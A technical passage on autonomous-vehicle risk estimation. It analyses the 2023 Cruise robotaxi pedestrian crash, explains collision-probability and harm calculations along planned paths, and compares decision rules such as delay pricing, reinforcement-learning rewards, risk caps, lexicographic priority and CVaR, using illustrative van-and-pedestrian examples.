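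The taxi's software estimated how severe a collision was and chose its response accordingly. Its severity levels corresponded to MAIS in reverse order and depended partly on what the car had hit and with which side. In this case, the software misjudged where the pedestrian was. It had also lost track of her as a pedestrian, but that did not cause the problem, because it treated everything that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user.

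The software determined the side of the impact from the object's tracked position just before the collision. At that moment the woman was so low and so close to the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it was designed to pull over into the outermost lane, out of the traffic, after a side impact. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

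A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

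An injury curve would not have revealed the danger of pulling over, because it describes people whom a car runs into, not people already under one. At 12 km/h, the illustrative pedestrian curve gives a probability of serious injury below 0.05. The software would also have needed to estimate where the pedestrian was after the impact. Suppose it had estimated a probability of only 0.1 that a person was under the car, and that driving on would seriously injure that person with probability 0.8. The expected harm of driving on would be 0.08. If another vehicle would hit the stationary taxi with probability 0.01, and that collision would cause serious injury with probability 0.1, the expected harm of staying put would be 0.001. With these illustrative numbers, pulling over would be the better choice only if the probability of a person being under the car were below about 1 in 800.

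Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian close by and then lost her. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

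Exponent and Koopman differ more on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. It sent the command to brake only 0.25 seconds before. Koopman takes this to mean that there was enough time, but only a car that reacted instantly could have used it. Stopping would have been much easier if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her. The recorded speeds put it roughly 23 metres from the point where it later hit her, and moderate braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in about 8 metres. These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted at that moment. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with the two colliding, but it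 checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the taxi's pulling over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". The extent of any further injury is hard to establish because two cars hit her, a wheel ran over her and the taxi dragged her, all within 12 seconds. Researchers cannot separate these events using a crash record with only one impact speed and one worst injury, and if they fit a curve to it, they would attribute all of her injuries to a single impact.

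In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, Cruise said the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

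## Calculating the risk of a planned path

A planned path is a sequence of positions and speeds that the vehicle could follow over the next few seconds. For each path, the computer has estimates of how likely each collision is and how much harm it would do. To get a single risk value for the path, it has to combine these estimates over all the ways a collision could happen at one moment, over successive moments, and over the people in danger.

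### The risk at one moment

Let $z$ stand for the other road user's position, heading and speed at a given moment. The forecast gives each possible $z$ a probability density $p(z)$. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of all $z$ in which the two bodies overlap, and $H(z)$ is the harm in that collision, the risk is

$$R = \int_{\mathcal{B}} H(z)\, p(z)\, dz.$$

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf et al.) defines risk this way and calls the harm "severity". The integral multiplies the harm in each colliding state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. A path that will probably miss someone narrowly still has some risk, because a few of that person's possible positions lie inside $\mathcal{B}$.

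If every collision does the same harm $h$, the harm moves outside the integral:

$$R = h \int_{\mathcal{B}} p(z)\, dz = h \cdot P(\text{collision}).$$

A planner that gives every collision the same penalty, as Schratter and colleagues' does, accounts only for how probable a collision is.

When harm varies, it is tempting to work out the average probability of a collision and the average harm separately, and then multiply them. This gives the wrong answer if both depend on speed. Suppose a car has to brake for a pedestrian and the road is equally likely to be dry or icy. The harm comes from the illustrative pedestrian curve, and the other numbers are illustrative too:

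| Road | Probability of hitting her | Impact speed | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.1 | 15 km/h | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Icy | 0.5 | 45 km/h | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Average | 0.3 | | 0.28 | 0.128 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084, which is a third too low. The missing part is the covariance between probability and harm:

$$E[pH] = E[p]\,E[H] + \operatorname{Cov}(p,H)$$

Here the covariance is positive (0.044) because ice makes a collision both more likely and more harmful. Multiplying the probability of a collision by the average harm gives the correct risk if the computer averages the harm over collisions only. Five out of six collisions happen on ice, so the average harm in a collision is 0.427, and the risk is 0.3 × 0.427 = 0.128.

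### Estimating the probability of a collision

Even with constant harm, the integral is hard to calculate, because whether two vehicles overlap depends on their shapes and on the angle between them. Monte Carlo sampling avoids the geometry. The computer draws, say, 10,000 positions and headings at random from the forecast, checks each one for an overlap, and uses the share that overlap as its estimate. This works for any shape and any distribution, but the result varies from one set of samples to the next. With $N$ samples and a true probability $P$, the standard error is

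$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N}}.$$

As with the world models, this takes many samples when collisions are rare. If the computer used 1,000 samples to estimate the 0.0016 probability of hitting the pedestrian at full speed, it would have a 20% chance of finding no collision and putting the risk at zero. It would need about 62,000 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true probability.

A faster approach is to replace each vehicle with a circle that covers it. Two circles overlap if the distance between their centres is no more than the sum of their radii, $R_c$, so the heading no longer matters. If the other vehicle's position is normally distributed, with independent errors along and across the road, the probability becomes a single integral:

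$$P = \int_{-R_c}^{R_c} f(y)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{R_c^2-y^2}-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\sqrt{R_c^2-y^2}-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right)\right] dy$$

Here $f$ is the density of the sideways position $y$, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the position along the road. The formula cuts the danger zone into thin strips and adds up the probability that the other vehicle's centre lies in each one. In *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations*, Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues (2024) evaluated it in 0.17 milliseconds, while estimating the probability from 10,000 random samples took 56 milliseconds.

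One circle fits a car badly, however. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide needs a circle with a radius of 2.46 metres, which extends almost 1.5 metres beyond each side. Several smaller circles in a row fit better. For a car of length $l$ and width $w$, the smallest radius at which $n$ evenly spaced circles cover the whole rectangle is

$$r = \sqrt{\left(\frac{l}{2n}\right)^2 + \frac{w^2}{4}}.$$

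Suppose two such cars pass each other in opposite lanes, with their centre lines 3.5 metres apart. The real gap between them is 1.5 metres, but the circles leave less:

| Circles per car | Radius | Gap between the circles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 m | none (they overlap by 1.4 m) |
| 2 | 1.51 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 | 1.25 m | 1.0 m |
| 4 | 1.15 m | 1.2 m |

With one circle per car, the computer would predict a certain collision every time it met oncoming traffic in such a lane.

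The 2024 method covers the autonomous vehicle with several circles and the other road user with one. Neighbouring circles overlap, so adding their collision probabilities counts some positions twice, and the method subtracts the probability of those positions. The result is an upper bound on the collision probability. Tolksdorf and colleagues also calculated a lower bound, using circles that fit entirely inside the car. In a simulated near miss at a junction, the two bounds differed by up to 0.07. That gap is far too wide for a probability like 0.0016, but they found that it narrows as the probability falls.

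In *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) cover both vehicles with several circles and allow the other vehicle's heading to be uncertain. For each position of the other vehicle, their program finds the range of headings at which each pair of circles would overlap. It merges these ranges so that no heading counts twice, and calculates the probability that the heading falls within them. It then averages this probability over the possible positions. The ranges depend only on the size of the vehicles, so the program can calculate them before the car sets off.

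With three circles per vehicle, the method was about 23 times faster than sampling 10,000 positions. Using more than three circles hardly improved accuracy for cars of this size. The method also works with a forecast that mixes several behaviours, such as turning and going straight, because the computer can weight the collision probability for each one.

The same team tested both methods in a simulation where a car had to overtake a slower vehicle while keeping the probability of a collision below 0.2 at each time step. They ran the planner eight times with identical settings, using 1,000 random samples for each estimate. The planner produced eight different paths, and in four runs it reached a point where it could find no permitted path. When it used the circles instead, it produced the same smooth path every time.

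Random variation near the limit explains much of this. If a path's true collision probability is 0.19, an estimate from 1,000 samples will exceed the limit of 0.2 about one time in five, so the planner may reject a path that it accepted a moment ago. Reusing the same random draws would make the estimates repeatable, but the estimates could still be too low. The test used a limit more than 100 times higher than the collision probabilities in the van example, so it is weak evidence of how either method performs when collisions are rare.

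A cruder shortcut is faster still but can fail badly. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, first check whether the vehicles would overlap if the other one were exactly at its predicted mean position. If not, they set the probability to zero. If so, they calculate

$$P = e^{-D^2/2},$$

where $D$ is the distance between the vehicles' positions, measured in standard deviations of the forecast. Beside the van, the pedestrian's predicted position is on the pavement, so this method would give keeping speed no risk at all. It can also be wrong when the vehicles do overlap. Suppose two 4.5-metre cars are in the same lane with their centres 2 metres apart, and the standard deviation is 0.5 metres. They are almost certain to be touching, but $D$ is 4 and the formula gives a probability of 0.0003.

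### Harm that depends on which parts collide

The circles can also help estimate harm, because they show which parts of the vehicles touch. The 2026 risk method by Tolksdorf and colleagues uses one circle for each section of a vehicle. In their worked example, each car has a front, a middle and a rear, and they multiply the kinetic-energy measure by 20 if a front hits a middle, by 5 if two fronts meet, and by 1 for any other pair. If several pairs overlap at once, the method averages their severities.

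They tried this on five simulated collisions between cars of 1,000 kg each. The results are in weighted units of energy, so they are not comparable with probabilities of injury:

| Collision | Autonomous car | Other car | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 15 m/s | 5 m/s | 330,000 |
| Autonomous car runs into the other's rear | 15 m/s | 5 m/s | 310,000 |
| Other car hits its side near the front | stationary | 13.9 m/s | 107,000 |
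| Other car hits the driver's door | stationary | 13.9 m/s | 121,000 |
| Other car hits its side near the rear | stationary | 13.9 m/s | 69,000 |

The method ranks an impact on the driver's door as more harmful than one near the front or rear. But the researchers chose the weights to produce this ranking, so the result only confirms that the calculation applies them correctly, not that the ranking matches real injuries.

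The head-on and rear-end results are surprisingly close, partly because the simulated cars drive through each other after the impact, so the two fronts eventually meet in the rear-end case as well. At first contact, the risks are 200,000 for the head-on collision and 150,000 for the rear-end one. The energy formula also narrows the gap, because it adds the squares of the two speeds for a head-on collision and subtracts one from the other for a rear-end collision. With speeds of 15 and 5 m/s, this gives 250 and 200. However, the energy that a crash can absorb depends on the square of the closing speed, which is 20 m/s for the head-on collision and 10 m/s for the rear-end one. The squares are 400 and 100, so before weighting the head-on collision should count four times as much, but the formula gives a ratio of only 1.25. A designer could avoid this by using an injury curve based on delta-v,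 since the method accepts other measures of severity.

Including severity adds very little computing time. With three circles per car, each risk estimate took 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop, 0.008 milliseconds more than the collision probability alone, and the preparation before driving took 6.5 seconds. With two circles, an estimate took 0.26 milliseconds and the preparation 1.6 seconds. A planner may have to check thousands of paths in each cycle. With three circles, checking 1,000 paths at 10 moments each would take 4.3 seconds for a single other vehicle, so the planner would have to run many estimates in parallel or rule out most paths with a faster test.

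The method's accuracy depends partly on the assumption that the autonomous vehicle's own motion is known exactly. This excludes cases like the icy road, where it is uncertain how well the brakes will work.

The method also assumes that the other vehicle's position, heading and speed are independent of each other. But a car that drives faster than expected also gets further than expected. Suppose an oncoming driver can reach the gap beside the van in time to cause a collision only by driving fast. Every collision would then happen at high speed. The method would still average the severity over all the driver's possible speeds, which is the same mistake as multiplying the average probability by the average harm.

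### Which part errs on the high side

Tolksdorf and colleagues proved that their method never underestimates the collision probability for a given forecast. The circles cover both rectangles, so the circles overlap whenever the rectangles do. The circles also overlap in some cases where the rectangles do not, which can only raise the estimate. If severity is constant, the risk estimate is never too low either.

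If severity varies, the calculated risk can be too low, because the method averages severities where several pairs of circles overlap. Suppose the front of one car hits the middle of another, but the circles for the two fronts also overlap. The weight should be 20, for the front hitting the middle, but the method averages this with the 5 for the two fronts and gets 12.5. Using the highest severity among the overlapping pairs would prevent this underestimate, though it would exaggerate the severity of some milder collisions.

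The proof also applies to the exact integral, which the computer only approximates. In the 2025 timing tests, Tolksdorf and colleagues evaluated the integral on a grid of 20 distances by 20 directions. For the 4.5-metre car, neighbouring points at the outer edge of this grid are more than 1.5 metres apart. If the forecast concentrates nearly all of its probability in a smaller area, the grid can miss most of it. Covering the vehicles with circles, even larger ones, also cannot compensate for a wrong forecast, such as a prediction that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement when she may step out.

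### Combining successive moments

A planner usually calculates the risk at a series of time steps along the path and then combines the results. Suppose the probability that the vehicles overlap is 0.001 at each of three steps. The probability of a collision on the whole path depends on how these three events are related.

Suppose a planned path has three time steps, and the car has a 0.001 probability of overlapping with an object at each step. If the overlaps are fully dependent, the same circumstances cause an overlap at all three steps or at none, so the probability for the whole path is also 0.001. For example, a car that drives into a stationary object may overlap with it at several steps in the simulation, but this is only one collision. If the overlaps are independent, each step adds a separate risk, and the probability of at least one overlap is 1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.002997.

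The correct calculation counts only the first collision:

$$P(\text{path}) = \sum_t P(\text{collision at } t \mid \text{none earlier}) \; P(\text{none earlier})$$

Two common shortcuts are to take the maximum over time or to add up all the steps:

| Method | Full dependence | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over time | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sum | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| First collision | 0.001 | 0.002997 |

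The true probability always lies between the maximum and the sum. It equals the maximum under full dependence and is almost exactly the sum under independence. Here the sum is three times the maximum, so using the wrong one in either case misstates the probability by a factor of about three.

Geisslinger and colleagues take the maximum of the risks of hitting the same road user at successive moments, because those risks are not independent. Li and Okhrin also take the maximum, but they assume that collisions at different time steps are independent. Under that assumption, the maximum underestimates the risk of the whole path.

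The highest collision probability at any single moment can understate the risk of the whole path, even when collision events at different moments are dependent. Suppose a small box has fallen somewhere on a 45-metre stretch of lane, with every position equally likely, and a 4.5-metre car drives the whole stretch. The probability that the car is over the box at any given moment is at most 0.1, but the car is certain to hit it. For such cases, Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, calculate the probability that the object lies anywhere in the area the vehicle sweeps over. They contrast this with falling debris, where a new piece may come down at any moment, so treating the moments as independent is more realistic.

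The sum has the opposite problem, and shorter time steps make it worse. If a designer divided the same few seconds into 3,000 steps and each still had an overlap probability of 0.001, the sum would be 3, which is impossible for a probability. The formula for independent events would give 0.95. As Paiola and colleagues note, the result of this formula approaches 1 as the steps become finer, so every path would eventually appear to lead to a collision.

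Longer time steps are unsafe because a collision can happen between checks. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) points out that neither adding the risks at each step nor combining them as independent events accounts for such collisions. At 14 m/s, a 4.5-metre car moves 7 metres in half a second, so checking its position every half second leaves 2.5 metres of road unchecked between checks.

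*A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (Altendorfer and Wilkmann, 2017) avoids counting the same overlap repeatedly by using the probability per second that the other vehicle crosses the car's boundary from outside. Adding up this rate over time gives the expected number of crossings, which is close to the collision probability if a second crossing is unlikely.

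A planner can also simulate whole futures and record the first collision in each. This accounts for dependence automatically, but it is slow when collisions are rare. *Parallel Multi-Hypothesis Algorithm for Criticality Estimation in Traffic and Collision Avoidance* (2020) describes a version that needs less computation because it compares a limited set of possible paths for each road user. It orders the predicted collisions by time and reduces the probability of each later collision, which can happen only if the earlier ones do not.

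To turn these probabilities into a risk, the computer multiplies the probability of a first collision at each moment by the harm at that moment:

$$R(\text{path}) = \sum_t P(\text{first collision at } t)\; H_t$$

If the car is braking, $H_t$ falls from one step to the next, so the result depends on which moment the software treats as the first contact. The calculation leaves out later impacts unless $H_t$ includes them. In the San Francisco crash, it would have counted the taxi hitting the pedestrian but not dragging her afterwards.

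### Adding up the risk beside the van

Combining the risks to several people is simpler. If risk means the expected number of people with serious injuries, the computer can add up everyone's risk, whether or not the injuries are independent. Geisslinger and colleagues use a different formula when they combine the autonomous vehicle's risks from several road users:

$$R = 1 - \prod_i (1 - R_i)$$

With their measure of harm, this is the probability that at least one of the collisions causes a serious injury, if the collisions are independent. When the risks are very small, it is almost equal to their sum.

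In the van example, the collision probabilities already cover the whole time in which the car passes the van, so they should not be added up over time steps. Repeating 0.0016 at 15 steps would give a total of 0.024. The computer only has to multiply each probability by the harm, which here is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. All these numbers are illustrative:

| Action | Risk to the pedestrian | Risk to each driver | Total risk |
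|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.0016 × 0.5 = 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Slow down | 0.0006 × 0.2 = 0.00012 | 0 | 0.00012 |
| Move over | 0.0008 × 0.5 = 0.0004 | 0.0002 × 0.3 = 0.00006 | 0.00052 |

In 100,000 such encounters, keeping speed would seriously injure 80 people on average, moving over 52 and slowing down 12. The total for moving over includes both drivers, since one collision can injure both. It does not show how much of the risk falls on the drivers and how much on the pedestrian, which matters for fairness. An expected value also does not show how bad the worst outcomes are, so some planners use tail-risk measures.

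Compared with keeping speed, slowing down reduces the probability of a collision by about 60% but the risk by 85%, because the remaining collisions are less harmful. Ranking actions by risk can therefore give a different order from ranking them by collision probability. In the earlier case where slowing down doubled the probability of the pedestrian stepping out, a collision was more likely after slowing down than after moving over. But the risk of slowing down would be 0.00024, less than half the risk of moving over.

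The result also depends on the belief that a pedestrian is there. Suppose the correct belief is 0.20 but the software uses 0.02, ten times too low. As with the tenfold error in the probability of her stepping out, only the risk to the pedestrian falls, and the risk from oncoming traffic stays the same:

| Action | Total risk with a belief of 0.20 | Total risk with a belief of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
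| Keep speed | 0.0008 | 0.00008 |
| Slow down | 0.00012 | 0.000012 |
| Move over | 0.00052 | 0.00004 + 0.00012 = 0.00016 |

Slowing down still has the lowest risk, but keeping speed now seems safer than moving over. The ranking of these two actions reverses at a belief of 0.06. The error would therefore matter most if the car could not slow down safely, for instance because another driver was close behind. Even if it could, the estimated benefit of slowing down instead of keeping speed would shrink from 0.00068 to 0.000068, so a small risk of a rear-end collision could be enough to make the software keep the car's speed unchanged.

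Moderate errors can also multiply into a large one. If the belief, the probability that the pedestrian steps out and the probability of then hitting her are each half the correct value, the estimated risk to her is one eighth of the correct value.

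## Choosing an action: risk, progress and fixed limits

Slowing down beside the van has the lowest risk of the three actions. But a car that always took the action with the lowest risk would never set off, so designers need a rule for how much risk to accept in return for progress. They can penalize delay, cap the risk, rank safety above everything else, or focus on the worst outcomes. Some designers avoid risk estimates and make the car keep fixed safe distances.

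### A price for delay

Many planners add up the drawbacks of each action and choose the one with the lowest total:

$$J(a) = R(a) + w\,[D(a) + U(a)]$$

Here $R(a)$ is the risk of action $a$, and $D(a)$ is the delay in seconds. $U(a)$ is the discomfort, measured in the seconds of delay that passengers would find equally bad. The weight $w$ is the number of expected serious injuries that the designer treats as equal to one second of delay.

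Suppose slowing down costs 2 seconds. Moving over costs no time, but passengers dislike the swerve as much as a delay of 1 second. These numbers are illustrative, like the risks:

| Action | Risk | Delay | Discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.0008 | 0 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Slow down | 0.00012 | 2 s | 0 | 0.00012 + 2w |
| Move over | 0.00052 | 0 | 1 s | 0.00052 + w |

Slowing down lowers the risk by 0.00068 compared with keeping speed, but takes 2 seconds longer. The software therefore slows down unless the designer values a second at more than 0.00034 expected serious injuries. Moving over is never the best choice, because it beats slowing down only when $w$ is above 0.0004, and at those values keeping speed beats both. With a belief of 0.02 instead of 0.20, the break-even value falls tenfold, to 0.000034.

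Converting such a value into money helps show whether it is reasonable. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest expressing every outcome in a currency, so that a designer can add them up without choosing weights. They point out that governments already price small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. If a serious injury counts for a tenth of that (an illustrative share), 0.00034 serious injuries are worth about $390, and 0.000034 are worth about $39, which is more than almost anyone would pay to arrive one second earlier.

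If time is worth $20 an hour, a second is worth about half a cent. A 2-second delay would be worthwhile if it prevented one serious injury in 100 million encounters. The car would therefore slow down for any van with more than about a 3 in a million chance of hiding a pedestrian. If ten cars behind it were also delayed by 2 seconds, the threshold would rise to about 3 in 100,000. The car would still slow down if it mistakenly estimated the chance at 0.02 instead of 0.20.

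### What published rewards imply

Researchers who train driving software by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) have seldom set their weights this way. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and reconstructed the rewards used in ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the software drove acceptably.

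For nine of the ten reward functions, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Under seven of the nine, the crash earned more. It's easy to design such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 100 points per kilometer, counted in proportion to the distance covered, and loses 40 for a crash. On a 1 km trip, crashing halfway earns 50 − 40 = 10 points, while staying parked earns none.

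A larger penalty fixes the order but may still permit a very high crash rate. To find the rate, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a trip has to succeed before driving is as good as staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward and $p$ is the probability of success, then

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

With a penalty of 250 points in the same example, a crash halfway scores −200 points. The equation becomes 0 = 100p − 200(1 − p), so p is 2/3. At this break-even point, the car would complete two trips for every crash, or one crash every 2.5 km. Any car that crashed less often would score more by driving than by staying parked. To raise the threshold to a million kilometres per crash, the designer would need a penalty of about 100 million points.

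Under all nine published rewards, software would score higher by driving than by staying parked, even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. Software trained on these rewards may also crash much less often than the comparison suggests, because avoiding a crash always earns a higher score.

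Mild crash penalties may help during training, because untrained software crashes constantly and may learn to stay parked if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues say designers can instead start with a low penalty and raise it to the true value as the software improves. They also advise keeping such training aids separate from the reward that defines good driving. At least 13 of the 19 publications mixed the two, for example by rewarding the car for staying in the middle of its lane or penalizing lane changes. In the van example, either would discourage the car from leaving a pedestrian more room.

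The problem remained three years later. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes rewards that add safety and progress with equal weight, and notes that designers who do choose weights have no intuitive guidelines for them. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure, in which a car learns to hit an obstacle that blocks its way because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed the penalty for a crash. If the penalty is 1 point for each step of waiting and 100 points for a crash, and the planner decides five times a second, the total for waiting exceeds the crash penalty after 20 seconds.

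Their own reward has no penalty for running out of time, and it penalizes a car for getting too close to other vehicles even if nothing happens. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, it reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with earlier rewards. The crash penalty now depends on speed:

$$-\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right)$$

This penalty is still a weak match for injury risk. If the top speed is 60 km/h, a crash at that speed is penalized 1.6 times as much as one at 15 km/h, but on the illustrative pedestrian curve it is more than 13 times as likely to cause serious injury. The reward also leaves out yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks, so the result is evidence about collisions between vehicles.

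### A cap on risk

Instead of pricing delay, a designer can ask for the fastest progress within a fixed risk limit. A *chance constraint* caps the probability of an event, such as P(collision) ≤ 0.001. A *constrained Markov decision process* caps an expected total over the whole drive:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

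Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the progress in one step, $C$ is the expected harm in that step and $d$ is the limit.

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) shows how to solve problems of this kind. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the vehicle takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. Total progress is the sum of $x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and total harm is the sum of $x(s,a)\,C(s,a)$. Both are linear in $x$, so standard linear programming finds the best policy if the number of states is manageable.

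Svegliato and colleagues use a constraint because a weighted sum mixes the task with the ethics. A small change in a weight can greatly alter behaviour, and it may be unclear how to measure an hour of delay and a broken leg on the same scale. In their user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and needed less time with separate constraints than when they modified the decision model directly. The researchers also calculate the "price of morality", the largest loss of task performance that the constraint causes from any starting state. A designer who sees this loss can reconsider the limit, which means weighing harm against time again.

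The choice of limit matters a great deal in the van example. This table shows the action with the least delay and discomfort among those within the limit, for the correct belief and for one that is ten times too low:

| Risk limit per encounter | Choice with a belief of 0.20 | Choice with a belief of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | keep speed | keep speed |
| 0.0006 | move over | keep speed |
| 0.0005 | slow down | keep speed |
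| 0.0001 | none allowed | keep speed |

With a limit of 0.001, the car takes nearly seven times the lowest available risk to save 2 seconds, because the rule does not favor reducing a risk that is already within the limit. The right-hand column shows a second weakness. Under the wrong belief, the estimated risk of keeping speed is within all four limits, although at $20 an hour the weighted sum would still have slowed the car.

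A limit per encounter is also of little use unless the designer knows how many encounters there will be. A car that passes 20 such vans a day at a risk of 0.0005 each would seriously injure someone every 100 days on average. A limit per hour or per kilometre avoids this problem, but it lets the car take a large risk at one van if the rest of the drive carried little risk.

A limit on average risk can also leave some pedestrians exposed to more risk than the limit. Suppose the average risk over many vans may not exceed 0.0003. Under the policy with the least total delay and discomfort, the car slows down for about 74% of the vans, chosen at random, and keeps its speed for the other 26%. The average risk is exactly 0.0003, but a pedestrian behind a van in the second group faces a higher one. The designer can prevent this by applying the limit to every encounter separately.

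### Safety first

A strict priority, or lexicographic, rule compares actions on risk first and considers delay only to break ties. Estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so delay would hardly ever count, and the car would wait a minute to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Errors in the estimates would also affect the car's choice. If two paths have estimated risks of 0.000120 and 0.000121, the difference may come entirely from the random samples that the computer used.

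Designers therefore add a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The software keeps every action whose risk is close to the minimum, and picks the fastest of them:

$$\min_{a}\, D(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(a) \le \min_{a'} R(a') + \varepsilon$$

With a tolerance of 0.0001, the car beside the van slows down, because both other actions exceed the minimum of 0.00012 by more than the tolerance. *A Review of Reward Functions* describes a learning method that uses thresholds in a similar way, for correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. Choosing the tolerance again means deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of progress.

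Abouelazm and colleagues also arrange goals in levels, but they add them up, giving lower levels smaller weights. Several lower goals, or one lower goal over many time steps, can therefore outweigh a higher one. They also put driving risk on the same level as progress, because software that gives progress the lowest weight may learn to stand still.

### The worst outcomes

An expected value treats one crash that injures three people as equal to three crashes that injure one person each. A designer who considers the single large crash worse can use *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average harm over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. It has a convenient formula:

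$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(H) = \min_{c}\Big[\,c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(H-c,\,0)\big]\Big]$$

The best value of $c$ is the smallest harm in the worst share of outcomes. The second term adds the average amount by which the outcomes in that share exceed $c$.

Suppose a car can brake in its lane, where it may hit a cyclist, or swerve, where it may hit a car with three people inside. In 1,000 such encounters (illustrative numbers), the outcomes are:

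| Action | Nobody injured | One person injured | Three people injured | Expected injuries per encounter | Average of the worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 996 | 4 | 0 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Swerve | 999 | 0 | 1 | 0.003 | 3 |

Swerving has the lower expected harm, but braking has the lower CVaR. In 100,000 encounters, braking injures 400 people and swerving injures 300, so braking to avoid the worst case leads to 100 more injuries. That is hard to justify if every injury counts equally, but easier if the estimates for swerving are much less reliable than those for braking.

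Whether CVaR changes the ranking of actions depends on the size of the tail. If the designer averages over the worst 1 in 100 outcomes, braking scores 0.4 and swerving 0.3, so the two actions rank the same way as they do by expected harm. Whenever the tail's probability, $\alpha$, is larger than the total probability of harm, CVaR equals the expected harm divided by $\alpha$. In the van example, no action has a collision probability above 0.0018, even if the car's errors raise it slightly, so a 1% or 5% tail would leave the ranking unchanged. A tail small enough to change the ranking consists of events so rare that there is little data for forecasting them.

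A simpler way to avoid gambles is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected reward. Naghshvar, Sadek and Wiggers (2018), in *Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty*, tested this in a simulation with a stationary object on a highway. The car could detect objects up to about 60 metres away, and its planner assumed a 10% chance that an object was standing at the limit of that range. Without the variance term, the car averaged 23.2 m/s and needed 76 metres to stop with a comfortable margin. With a small variance term, it averaged 19.2 m/s and needed 53 metres. The improvement was in safety margin, because the faster car could still have stopped in about 40 metres by braking as hard as possible.

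Unlike CVaR, variance counts better-than-expected outcomes against an action. Suppose one action always incurs a penalty of 10 points, while another incurs either 10 or nothing with equal probability. The second is never worse, but its expected penalty is 5 and its variance is 25. A planner that adds the two scores it 30 and chooses the first action, which scores 10.

### When every path exceeds the limit

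A cap on risk can't determine which path to take if every path exceeds it, as with the limit of 0.0001 beside the van. Geisslinger and colleagues solve this by sorting paths into four validity levels and choosing from the highest level that contains any path. A path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk goes into a lower level, so the car uses it only if the higher levels are empty. In their example, a car behind a cyclist may not overtake because the risk is too high and staying behind is a valid alternative.

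The cost function changes with the level. Among valid paths, the software minimizes a weighted sum of risk, mobility and comfort. If no path is valid, it minimizes risk alone until one is. With a limit of 0.0001, the car beside the van would therefore slow down.

A tiny change in risk can therefore abruptly change how the car drives. Suppose the limit is 0.0001. If the safest path has a risk of 0.000099, the car still weighs risk against delay. If the estimate rises to 0.000101, the car ignores delay and may brake sharply for a tiny reduction in risk. A designer can reduce such jumps by gradually lowering the weight on delay as the risk approaches the limit.

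Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of the limit open. They suggest today's human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to demand much more safety from autonomous vehicles. They also think society should decide the value, because other road users bear the risk too.

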